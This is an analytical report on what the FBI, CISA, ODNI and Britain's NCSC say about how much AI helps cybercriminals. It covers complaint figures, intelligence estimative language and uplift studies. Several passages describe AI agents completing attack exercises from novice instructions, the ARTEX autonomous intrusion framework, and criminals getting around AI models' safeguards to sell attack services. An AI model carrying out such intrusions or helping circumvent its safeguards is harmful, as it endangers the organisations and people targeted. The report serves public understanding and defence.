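# What the FBI, CISA and ODNI say about how much AI helps cybercriminals

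## The three agencies and the meaning of "uplift"

In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) have warned the public, Congress or network defenders about criminals who use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the concern is about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. Criminals might use it to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up money, passwords or access. They might also use it to help write ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that they can demand payment.

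When an agency says that criminals "use AI", it isn't necessarily saying that AI makes them more dangerous. A forger who switches from a typewriter to a word processor has a new tool, but finding out whether he passes more forged cheques takes a comparison with how many he passed before. How far an agency attempts such a comparison depends a good deal on its job and on the kind of document it is writing.

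### Who writes what, and for whom

The FBI investigates crime, and it learns of much online crime from the victims. It runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, the central hub for reporting cyber-enabled crime. The centre began taking complaints in 2000 as the Internet Fraud Complaint Center. It changed its name in 2003 because people were also reporting hacking, extortion and identity theft, and the categories kept overlapping. IC3 analyses the complaints and shares the results with law enforcement, for investigations and intelligence, and with the public, for awareness. It publishes announcements for the public and separate alerts for industry. The public announcements are generally warnings, and *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* opens with "The FBI is warning the public".

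CISA describes itself as the nation's cyber defense agency and as national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure, the systems (such as power, water and hospitals) that the country depends on. It is neither a police force nor an intelligence service, and its readers are mostly the people who defend networks. CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* distinguishes alerts, which are short notices of recent or high-impact threats, from advisories, which detail how attackers work and how to detect and stop them. Advisories may draw on what CISA's staff learned while responding to real incidents. The agency also publishes plans for its own work, including a roadmap for AI, which its *Artificial Intelligence* page presents as a "whole-of-agency plan". Such a plan lists what an agency intends to do about a threat but need not estimate how large the threat is.

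ODNI coordinates the US intelligence agencies, including the FBI's intelligence arm. The U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a yearly report on worldwide threats, the Annual Threat Assessment, prepared with the heads of those agencies. The report must be unclassified, although an annex may stay secret to protect sources and methods, and congressional committees can question the Director about it in open session. The 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) focuses on the most direct and serious threats of the coming year and is written for policymakers, the armed forces and domestic law enforcement.

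These readers want different things, so the agencies word their publications differently. A public warning works if it leads someone to hang up on a caller or check a request for money another way. Because ignoring a true warning can lose a family its savings and acting on a false one takes only a few minutes, an agency has good reason to warn people after seeing a few cases, without first establishing how common a scam is or whether it works better than older ones. It also has reason to state the warning flatly, since qualifications would only give readers an excuse to do nothing. Much the same is true of CISA's alerts, which the agency recommends to readers who need "immediate awareness" and "a rapid response".

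An official who must divide a budget between cybercrime, drug trafficking and missile defence needs to know how probable each threat is and how good the evidence is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that binds all the intelligence agencies, therefore requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption, weigh rival explanations and explain any change from an earlier judgement. It also forbids them to shape an assessment to advocate a policy. The directive exempts "purely law enforcement information", which partly explains why an FBI warning can lack the probability words common in intelligence assessments. The absence of those words does not indicate that the FBI is certain.

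### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and without it. Researchers borrowed the idea from medical trials. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how access to an AI system affects people's performance at a task, relative to a control group. They call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

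The comparison has to be with "the same attacker" because, if criminals who use AI steal more than those who don't, the reason may be that more skilled criminals adopted AI first. A criminal can also use AI and get no uplift. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write the letter he would have written himself, send it to the same people and get the same replies.

Uplift can take three forms. Volume uplift means more attempts for the same time and money. Quality uplift means a higher success rate per attempt, for example because a message is more believable. Capability uplift means a person can carry out an attack that they couldn't before.

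A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A fraudster sends 1,000 phishing messages a week and 1% of them succeed, so he gets 10 victims. If AI lets him send 10,000 messages a week that are no better written, he gets 100 victims, and the gain comes entirely from volume. If he still sends 1,000 but AI makes them convincing enough that 3% succeed, he gets 30 victims because of the higher quality. With both improvements he gets 300, because the two gains multiply. Now suppose that he can't program and uses AI to break into a company's network. This is capability uplift, and it can't be expressed as a multiple because the number of break-ins he could attempt without AI was zero.

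The example is simplified. Sending ten times as many messages may trigger more spam filters and lower the success rate below 1%, and a fraudster with 100 victims needs time to talk to them all. Someone who sees only the number of victims also can't tell the forms of uplift apart. A rise from 10 victims to 30 could come from better messages, three times as many messages, or two more fraudsters working without AI.

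Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put the same arithmetic into models of nine kinds of attack. They calculate the expected yearly loss from four factors:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They estimate each factor twice, once with AI and once for a baseline with little or no AI. Their "efficacy uplift" is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, which is the same as quality uplift. Their "volume uplift" multiplies the ratio for attackers by the ratio for attempts, so it counts both new criminals and existing ones who make more attempts. They also measure "target uplift", the ability to go after larger, richer and better defended victims. This comes closest to capability uplift, though a gang that moves from small firms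 to big ones may just be getting better at something it could already do.

Murray and colleagues found that no single factor drove the increase across all nine models, and that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The estimators reasoned, among other things, that more attempts raise the risk of detection and that criminals lack the infrastructure to run them. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of security experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The four-factor structure is more useful than the numbers because it requires anyone who claims that AI has increased crime to say which factor has changed.

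The hardest part of any such comparison is deciding what "without AI" means. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies, and found that they defined the control group differently. Some let it use only internet search or other non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts to consult. As AI spreads into ordinary software, people without AI become harder to find, and members of a control group can easily cheat by using it. The baseline also changes over time. If every criminal already has last year's chatbot, the uplift from this year's may look small even though the uplift compared with having no AI is large.

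The question of how much uplift counts also often goes unanswered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety rules, faults one developer for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" without defining "material".

### Novices, skilled criminals and states

Uplift also depends on who is using the AI. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats highly capable states, skilled criminals and novices separately. Murray and colleagues use a finer scale of five levels, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable state institutions. Novices have the most to learn, so they are the obvious candidates for capability uplift. Skilled criminals can already break in, so they gain mainly in speed, scale and success rate, unless AI lets them breach a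 class of target they couldn't before.

RAND, an American research institute, tested part of this for the British government's AI Security Institute. Its study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI tools on three exercises, each a complete attack. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Most of the novices' gain came at the start, where AI seems to have given them enough initial help or encouragement to continue. But the differences were generally too small to rule out chance, and almost everybody failed the harder exercises, with or without AI. Some of the difficulty came from the models, which refused requests from half of the participants who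 had AI.

The trial ended in January 2026, and its findings were soon out of date. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results from giving the same exercises to Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. With simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, the models solved every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. For a novice facing the harder exercises, that is capability uplift. Nobody was defending the targets, so the result does not show that a novice would succeed against a well-run company. It does show that an uplift finding is of little use unless readers know the date of the models tested.

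*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) deals with biological weapons, but its reasoning about states also applies to cyberattacks. State actors may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest gain can matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialists, private data and advanced equipment. A small improvement to a team that already penetrates foreign ministries could do more harm than a large improvement to a teenager's abilities. In the models of Murray and colleagues, the AI of 2025 gave its largest boost to amateur phishing, but they otherwise found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the uplift. For top-level state espionage, the estimated risk even fell. The estimators expected the AI of the time to hinder attackers slightly at several points, and these small losses multiplied into a large one. A quirk in how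 they stated their uncertainty seems to have lowered the figure further.

### Estimative language

Intelligence analysts seldom have trials to go on, and they state their conclusions in fixed terms of probability, called estimative language. Sherman Kent's essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, published by the CIA, illustrates the need for such terms with a briefing on a foreign airfield. The briefer uses "almost certainly" for a judgement that is 90% likely rather than 100%. The briefer also has to choose between "possible" and "probably" when describing whether the other side will lengthen the runways, which it may not have decided itself.

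For decades analysts had no common rule for such choices. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among the estimates that used language about confidence without explaining it. Congress responded with a law in 2004, and a directive on analytic standards followed in 2007. The bands below come from the current American standards and from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

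| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
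| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The scales are similar but not interchangeable. The British one leaves gaps between its bands, and its middle term, "realistic possibility", means somewhat less than an even chance, which few readers will guess. When the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski asked more than 5,000 people to put numbers on such phrases, "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers, as he reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. The UK government also cautions its analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but don't commit the writer to one.

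Both countries distinguish probability from confidence, which depends on how sound the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can call something likely but have low confidence in that estimate because the sources are limited or the subject is changing quickly. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

Neither measure gives the size of an effect. In an invented example, an analyst writes that "AI will almost certainly make phishing more effective." On either scale, that means a probability of 95% or more. The judgement would be correct whether the success rate of the fraudster's 1,000 messages tripled or only rose from 1% to 1.1%, which is one extra victim a week.

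## FBI warnings and complaint figures

By spring 2024, FBI officials were saying that AI helped criminals make more attempts and improve them. Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director in the bureau's cyber division, told a privacy conference on 3 April that AI had reduced the work an attack takes and made email fraud more convincing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Accelerating Cybercriminal Activity and Defenses, FBI Says* (2024).

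On 8 May the FBI's San Francisco field office warned the public of an "escalating threat". According to RWC Pulse, a local news site, the office said that criminals use AI to tailor phishing messages to the recipient in correct English, "increasing the likelihood of successful deception and data theft". It did not say by how much. The office also warned of cloned voices and videos that imitate people the victim trusts. At a cybersecurity conference in the city, the FBI said that AI enhances "schemes that attackers already use" and adds speed, scale and automation, according to i-HLS's *The FBI Releases Warning of AI Voice Cloning Scams*. The FBI is describing volume and quality uplift, but not capability uplift.

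### The announcement of December 2024

The FBI's announcement of 3 December 2024 on generative AI and financial fraud is the most detailed of the early warnings. The FBI says it is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, and lists examples under text, images, audio and video.

The FBI's examples of how criminals use AI-generated text mostly involve volume. Criminals create large numbers of fake social media profiles and write to more victims in less time. They also put chatbots on fraudulent websites to steer visitors towards malicious links. A chatbot can save a fraudster with 100 victims some of the time needed to talk to them all. AI translation also improves the quality of the text, because foreign criminals use it to remove grammar and spelling mistakes that might have warned an American reader.

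The FBI's concern about AI-generated images is mainly that they make scams more believable. Criminals generate profile photos, forged driver's licences and police credentials, pictures of celebrities endorsing counterfeit goods, and scenes of disasters to raise money for fake charities. They also make pornographic pictures of a victim and demand payment, a form of sextortion. This comes closer to capability uplift, because a blackmailer who has no intimate picture of the victim can now make one.

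In the audio examples, criminals clone a relative's voice to ask urgently for money, or use a cloned voice to get into someone's bank account. In the video examples, they pose as a company executive or police officer in a live call, "prove" to an online contact that they are real, or promote a fake investment.

Whether voice cloning counts as capability uplift depends on how one describes the attack. Fraudsters were phoning grandparents and posing as their grandchildren long before AI could copy a voice, so cloning improves the quality of an existing scam. But few criminals could imitate a particular customer's voice well enough to convince a bank without AI. The announcement does not make this distinction. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) notes that people have manipulated video and audio "for decades" and that the change is in how widely available the technology is.

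The FBI opens its announcement by saying that AI lets criminals defraud people on a larger scale, and that the larger scale "increases the believability of their schemes". This confuses scale with believability, since a scam doesn't become more believable because more people receive it. The FBI also switches between saying that criminals "use", "can use" and "may use" AI, so readers can't tell which schemes it had seen and which it only thought possible. It gives no number of victims, describes no actual case, and doesn't compare these schemes with fraud committed without AI. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helps criminals, though that doesn't make it a bad warning.

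### Looking for distorted hands

One of the FBI's tips in December 2024 was to check pictures and videos for "subtle imperfections", such as misshapen hands, odd-looking teeth or shadows that fall the wrong way. Such advice quickly becomes less useful as AI models improve. It can also backfire, because someone who checks the hands and finds them normal may trust the video more.

In May 2025, IC3 repeated the list of telltale flaws almost unchanged, but added that AI-generated content had become "often difficult to identify" and that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. An FBI update from July 2026 includes both the list and the acknowledgment that fakes are often hard to identify. The two are compatible, since a visible flaw still exposes a fake even if most fakes no longer have one, but the FBI does not tell readers that content without visible flaws may also be fake.

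The FBI's other advice is more reliable because it doesn't depend on spotting a fake, so it works equally well however convincing the fake is. In 2024 the FBI told people to hang up, look up the organisation's number themselves and call back. In 2026 it told them to type IC3's address directly into the browser and avoid sponsored search results.

### Impersonating officials

The May 2025 warning, unlike the one from December 2024, describes a real campaign. IC3 reported that since April, unknown people had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials, or people who knew them. After some friendly conversation, the impersonators sent a link, supposedly for continuing the conversation on another messaging platform, that could give them access to the target's accounts. They could then use the contacts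 they found there to approach other people. On 19 December 2025 the FBI announced that the impersonation was continuing.

IC3 said that criminals were using AI-generated audio "more frequently" to seem more believable, but gave no figures for the trend. It also did not say how many officials had received messages or how many had clicked on the link. The impersonators used ordinary text messages in the same campaign, so comparing text with cloned voice was at least conceivable.

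AI was seldom the main subject of FBI warnings in these years. Of the 37 public service announcements the FBI lists for 2025, only one mentions AI or deepfakes (realistic AI-generated video, images or audio of real people) in its title. Where other announcements mention AI, they describe it as one tool among several. For example, the bureau refers readers interested in AI to its warnings about fake investment clubs and about "virtual kidnapping", in which criminals demand a ransom for someone they have not taken.

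By July 2026, the FBI reported, scammers had made AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader urging people to file complaints on a counterfeit IC3 website. The scammers used the site to request each visitor's name, contact details, the type of scam and the amount lost, and promised that someone would be in touch. They were thus collecting a list of people who had already fallen for one fraud. The same update describes another version of the scheme, in which a scammer poses as an FBI agent on Facebook Messenger and sends the victim a link to "update" an existing report. The FBI mentions no AI in that version and does not report how many people either version deceived.

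### The $893 million

In April 2026 the FBI published its first figures on AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* notes that the FBI's yearly report on complaints to IC3 had never had a section on the subject before. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, or 2.2% of the 1,008,597 total. Losses in those complaints came to $893,346,472, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total.

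The FBI counts a complaint as "AI-related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This definition is broad and does not require anyone to examine a recording, identify the software or catch the criminal. IC3 gives each classified complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can add descriptors such as "AI-related", which record a tool or medium and are "for tracking purposes only".

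The figure may be too low because many victims can't tell whether criminals used AI. The recipient of a fluent phishing email can't know whether a chatbot wrote it, and a company whose files are locked sees the ransom note but not how the criminals wrote their code. The percentages for different crimes fit this explanation, but they are approximate because the FBI's breakdown by crime covers only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints.

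| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI share of complaints | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% | $1.2 million |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
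| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | none reported |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |

Phishing was the first danger listed in the San Francisco office's warning, yet it has one of the lowest AI shares in the table. The complaints don't show whether criminals use AI for phishing much less than the FBI feared or victims seldom notice when they do. Phishing depends mostly on text, where AI leaves little trace, whereas investment fraudsters often show victims a video of a celebrity or chief executive, which the victim may later recognise as fake.

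The figure may also be too high. Some victims will blame AI for a voice that a human impersonator produced, or for a stolen photo. The definition also doesn't require the fraudster to have used AI. A victim who bought shares in an imaginary trading robot "powered by AI" will refer to AI in the complaint even if the fraudster used none. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, so such complaints could inflate the figure considerably, but the FBI doesn't report how many there are. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* called the $632 million in investment losses "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but a reference to AI in a complaint doesn't establish that the fraudster used it.

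The FBI suggests that the $632 million is an undercount. It compares that figure with the more than $8 billion that people lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". The FBI is probably right, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers used no AI.

Even a perfect count would measure how often criminals used AI, not how much they gained from it. The largest source of loss in 2025 was cryptocurrency investment fraud, at $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes much of it to organised gangs in Southeast Asia, which force victims of human trafficking to run the scams. The bureau also reports that investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of seemingly different conversations quickly. A victim's complaint would not show whether a gang used a chatbot to replace a captive worker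 or to reach more people. If the gang replaces the worker and deceives the same people out of the same savings, all of those losses become AI-related, but AI has not increased the amount stolen. If the chatbot lets the gang talk to five times as many people, the increase may be large.

The average AI-related complaint in the report involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. Much of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, since investment fraud involves unusually large losses and makes up about a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the gap narrows to roughly $145,000 against $118,500. That remaining gap could be evidence of uplift, with AI making the scams more profitable, but it could equally mean that richer gangs took up AI first, or that people who lost more money wrote longer complaints and were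 more likely to mention AI.

IC3 did not record the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024, so its 2025 figure for AI-related losses cannot be compared with those years. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if none of the recorded $893 million in AI-related losses would have occurred without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise, and less if AI had already caused some losses in 2024. The share could be considerably higher if many AI-related losses went uncounted.

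### From fraud to intrusions

Complaints are a particularly poor guide to break-ins, as the 16 AI-related ransomware cases suggest. In autumn 2026 the FBI's warnings turned towards break-ins. In September its officials said that AI was bolstering the country's adversaries and urged organisations to fix software flaws continuously instead of every quarter (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). On 16 October the FBI and CISA jointly warned of possible AI-powered attacks on election officials and voters before the midterm elections (EconoTimes, 2026, *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms*).

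The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, is much more specific. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX is a freely available program that automates such attacks. It connects to AI models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek rather than having its own, and a user can set it a goal in ordinary language. Its developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others already had copies.

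The FBI asserted in this alert that ARTEX enables attackers "with minimal technical expertise" to carry out complex operations against several targets at once. This is the closest the FBI comes to claiming that AI gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack. The claim is plausible because AI agents had already completed entire attack exercises against undefended targets, with instructions a novice could give. But the FBI identifies no novice attacker in its summary. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, describes the users as criminals and nation-states, and state hackers usually have technical expertise.

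The FBI reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, the control an administrator has, in under three hours. It does not say how long a skilled team usually takes without ARTEX, and "some" may mean only the fastest few. It also names two campaigns. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The other campaign affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a data backup service, but published versions of the warning conflict on what happened. In the copy on IC3's website, the attack gave "access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning other organisations' accounts. The text reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to "attempted sign-ins" to them. An attempted sign-in may fail, so this version does not establish that the attackers got into any of those accounts.

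The FBI's warning of 5 December 2026, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, is broader. The bureau calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. It says attackers have run such campaigns around the world "since at least October 2026" against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. AI-driven intrusions must have begun earlier, because the November alert dates the use of ARTEX against government and other targets to "at least August". The FBI doesn't explain the later date, which may refer to a different set of campaigns.

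The FBI bases its technical description on reports from the public and its own investigations. The signs of AI use it describes are unusually fast decisions, quick retries of failed requests in modified form, and immediate use of newly found passwords. These signs indicate automation, and the FBI acknowledges that different AI tools look alike. It advises organisations to let their systems cut off compromised accounts automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards, because the attacks move much faster than human ones. This advice assumes that AI makes attacks faster, but the FBI gives no success rates with or without AI. Whether speed also leads to more successful break-ins depends on how many defenders can respond in time.

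### "Super intelligence"

The December warning refers to AI throughout as "super intelligence", or SI, because of a change in federal terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order makes SI the preferred term in official federal documents, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

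*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that "superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies still write "AI". In its November alert, the FBI used "super intelligence" for the agents in ARTEX, which run on commercial and freely available language models. It did not claim that criminals had obtained a superhuman intellect. "AI-enabled" in the bureau's 2024 warnings and "SI-enabled" in its 2026 warnings therefore mean the same thing, and the change of name is not evidence of a leap in what criminals can do.

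The FBI published a list of internet addresses with the warning, 102 by the count in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Defenders can search their records for these addresses, but the list is not a count of attacks or attackers, because one attacker can use many addresses. The FBI also cautions that an address may since have passed to a harmless user. As *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out, the FBI did not say which government or law enforcement bodies the attackers had targeted, who the attackers were, or whether it had arrested or charged anyone. It also did not give a number of incidents, although CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

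## Intelligence judgements from ODNI and the British NCSC

Intelligence analysts, unlike the FBI, are responsible for judging how a threat will develop. But the US agencies' Annual Threat Assessments of 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not judge how much AI helps criminals. Britain's NCSC did so in January 2024, before any of the three was published, and gave separate ratings for different types of attacker.

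### Criminals and AI in three Annual Threat Assessments

In its 2024 assessment, dated 5 February, the U.S. Intelligence Community listed "AI-generated computer viruses" among the possible unintended consequences of progress in AI, along with deepfakes, misinformation and new chemical weapons. The agencies did not say who might make such viruses, how likely this was, or whether the viruses would work better than human-written ones.

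Seven pages later, in a passage on cybercrime, the agencies describe how the criminal service economy was "lowering the technical bar for entry for new actors". Cheap, anonymous online infrastructure and the profits from ransomware had led criminals to specialise, so newcomers no longer needed every skill themselves. The passage doesn't mention AI, though the quoted phrase could easily be mistaken for evidence of AI uplift. It still matters to the argument about AI, because rented tools and services could provide a rival explanation for any increase in the number of unskilled people carrying out ransomware attacks after 2024.

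When the agencies discussed the misuse of AI in 2024, they mostly meant misuse by governments. They reported that China was experimenting with generative AI in influence operations and that Russia was making deepfakes. Officials expressed similar concerns at the hearings on the report, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Brett Holmgren, then the State Department's intelligence chief, said that generative AI would "essentially lower the barrier" for states and others with few resources. He was claiming capability uplift, but for election interference.

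In March 2025 the U.S. Intelligence Community moved criminals to the front of its report, ahead of China and Russia. The agencies described a ransomware attack on the largest payment processor for American healthcare, which disrupted prescriptions and forced some ambulances to take patients elsewhere. They also described attacks on water utilities. They stressed how poorly defended the targets were and did not mention AI. They wrote that international criminals use "enabling technologies", but their only example was digital currency, which helps criminals launder money.

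In the 2025 report's chapter on China, the agencies judged that the Chinese military "probably plans" to use language models to spread deceptive information, imitate people and "enable attack networks". They gave no similar judgement of how likely criminals were to use AI in attacks.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 report has a section on AI, which is mainly about economic leadership, advanced chips, competition with China and the use of AI in war. On hacking, the agencies write there only that AI "has the potential" to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations". They don't give a probability or indicate whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminals but doesn't mention AI. In it, the agencies report that ransomware groups are moving to "faster, high-volume attacks". This shift is what you would expect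 if AI were helping criminals carry out more attacks, but the agencies don't explain it.

### Gabbard's testimony

On 18 March 2026, the day the written report was released, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, went further than the report. She told the Senate Intelligence Committee that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, according to *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026). She added that attackers and defenders would both use AI to improve their "speed and effectiveness". She said she was presenting the agencies' assessment, not her own opinion.

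"Likely" means a probability of 55–80%, but "accelerate" is less clear. It could mean that individual attacks take less time or that the threat as a whole grows faster. Gabbard's sentence about AI came directly after one about ransomware groups' faster attacks, so her listeners may have assumed that AI was the cause, although she did not say so.

Gabbard gave one example, saying that "cyber actors" used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort data from government, healthcare and emergency bodies, and from religious institutions. The victims match those in a threat report that Anthropic published that month about a criminal who used its Claude model. The case shows that someone used AI for extortion, but Gabbard did not compare it with what the same attacker could have done without AI.

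Whether this is an example of crime depends on who was responsible. Defense One reported that Gabbard described a "China-run" operation. She named no country in the Senate statement as delivered, in the prepared version in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), or in her statement to the House committee the next day, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026). The words Defense One quotes come from the opening statement. Unless Gabbard blamed China in answer to a question, Defense One made the attribution itself.

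### How the NCSC graded uplift

On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the following two years. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, but that attackers would not all benefit equally. It divided attackers into three groups and graded how much AI would help each group in five activities. The grades, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

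| Activity | Novices | Organised criminals, capable states, firms selling to states | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Uplift | Moderate | Moderate |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Significant, from a low base | Uplift | Uplift |
| Making malware and exploits | Moderate, from a low base | Minimal | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | None | Minimal | Minimal |
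| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The novices in this table are less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and "hacktivists", who hack for a political cause. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

The NCSC uses "capability uplift" to mean any improvement in what an attacker can do, including improvements in quality, such as more convincing messages. Its key ranks plain "uplift" above "moderate uplift", which few people would guess. The table gives the size of the uplift for every entry except malware made by the most capable states, for which it gives a probability. The NCSC attaches no numbers to the grades, so "significant" could mean that a novice's phishing succeeds twice as often or ten times as often.

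The table nevertheless contains much more information than the US agencies published in three years. The NCSC estimated both how much AI would help less skilled attackers and how likely this was. It judged that by 2025 they would "almost certainly" gain significant uplift in operations such as spear phishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person).

The NCSC also explained how this could lead to more ransomware. Ransomware criminals need passwords or other ways into a network before they can lock or steal anything, and better phishing gets them more of these. AI therefore "lowers the barrier" for novices who want to get into systems and gather information, and this would "likely" add to the ransomware threat. "Likely" means only 55–75%, which seems reasonable, because ransomware attackers have more to do after breaking in, and the table shows no uplift for novices in moving through a network.

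The NCSC also thought it "almost certain" that capable groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay, which would let novices buy tools they could not make. These sales would add AI to the criminal service economy that the US agencies described two weeks later. A novice who rents an AI phishing kit benefits from both AI and the service economy, so it is hard to tell which of them explains an influx of unskilled criminals.

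The NCSC's text and table on malware are difficult to reconcile. In the text, the NCSC expects any limited uplift to go to attackers who are "already capable", because the work still needs human expertise, but the table shows novices gaining moderately and organised criminals only minimally. Perhaps the NCSC meant that novices would obtain simple tools that organised criminals already had, while only skilled people could use AI to make better ones. It does not explain the discrepancy, which matters for judging whether AI was turning novices into malware writers.

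The NCSC says it combined classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, but it cites no attack, experiment or count to support any grade. Readers therefore can't tell which grades are based on observed attacks and which on reasoning about what language models do well. The grades are expert forecasts, and the NCSC assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI during the period.

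### The outlook to 2027

In its assessment of 7 May 2025, which has no table of grades, the NCSC shifted its main concern from the use of AI to deceive people to its use to find flaws in software. It judged that the most important development by 2027 would "highly likely" be the use of AI to discover flaws and write exploits for them. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. The NCSC expected a "digital divide" between organisations that could keep up and a large number that could not.

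This differs from the way AI would help criminals in the 2024 forecast. If AI lets a criminal exploit a published flaw before most organisations have installed the fix, more of his attempts will succeed even though his skills are unchanged. The gain also depends on how slowly victims update their systems.

The NCSC still expected AI to help novices improve "from a low base", now at opportunistic information gathering and disruptive attacks. Novices would rely on skilled criminals, who would get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial penetration testing tools and then offer them as a service. Skilled attackers would also automate more of their own work, but the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved.

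One of the NCSC's main judgements is that, if defences lag or do not change, there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The NCSC does not say how likely defences are to lag, and the judgement cannot be tested if defences improve.

### Forecasts and events

The period covered by the 2024 forecast has ended, but it is hard to tell whether it was right. The NCSC proposed that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyberattacks would "indicate" that attackers had used AI effectively. This is a poor test, because attacks could also increase if ransomware became more profitable or criminals rented out better tools.

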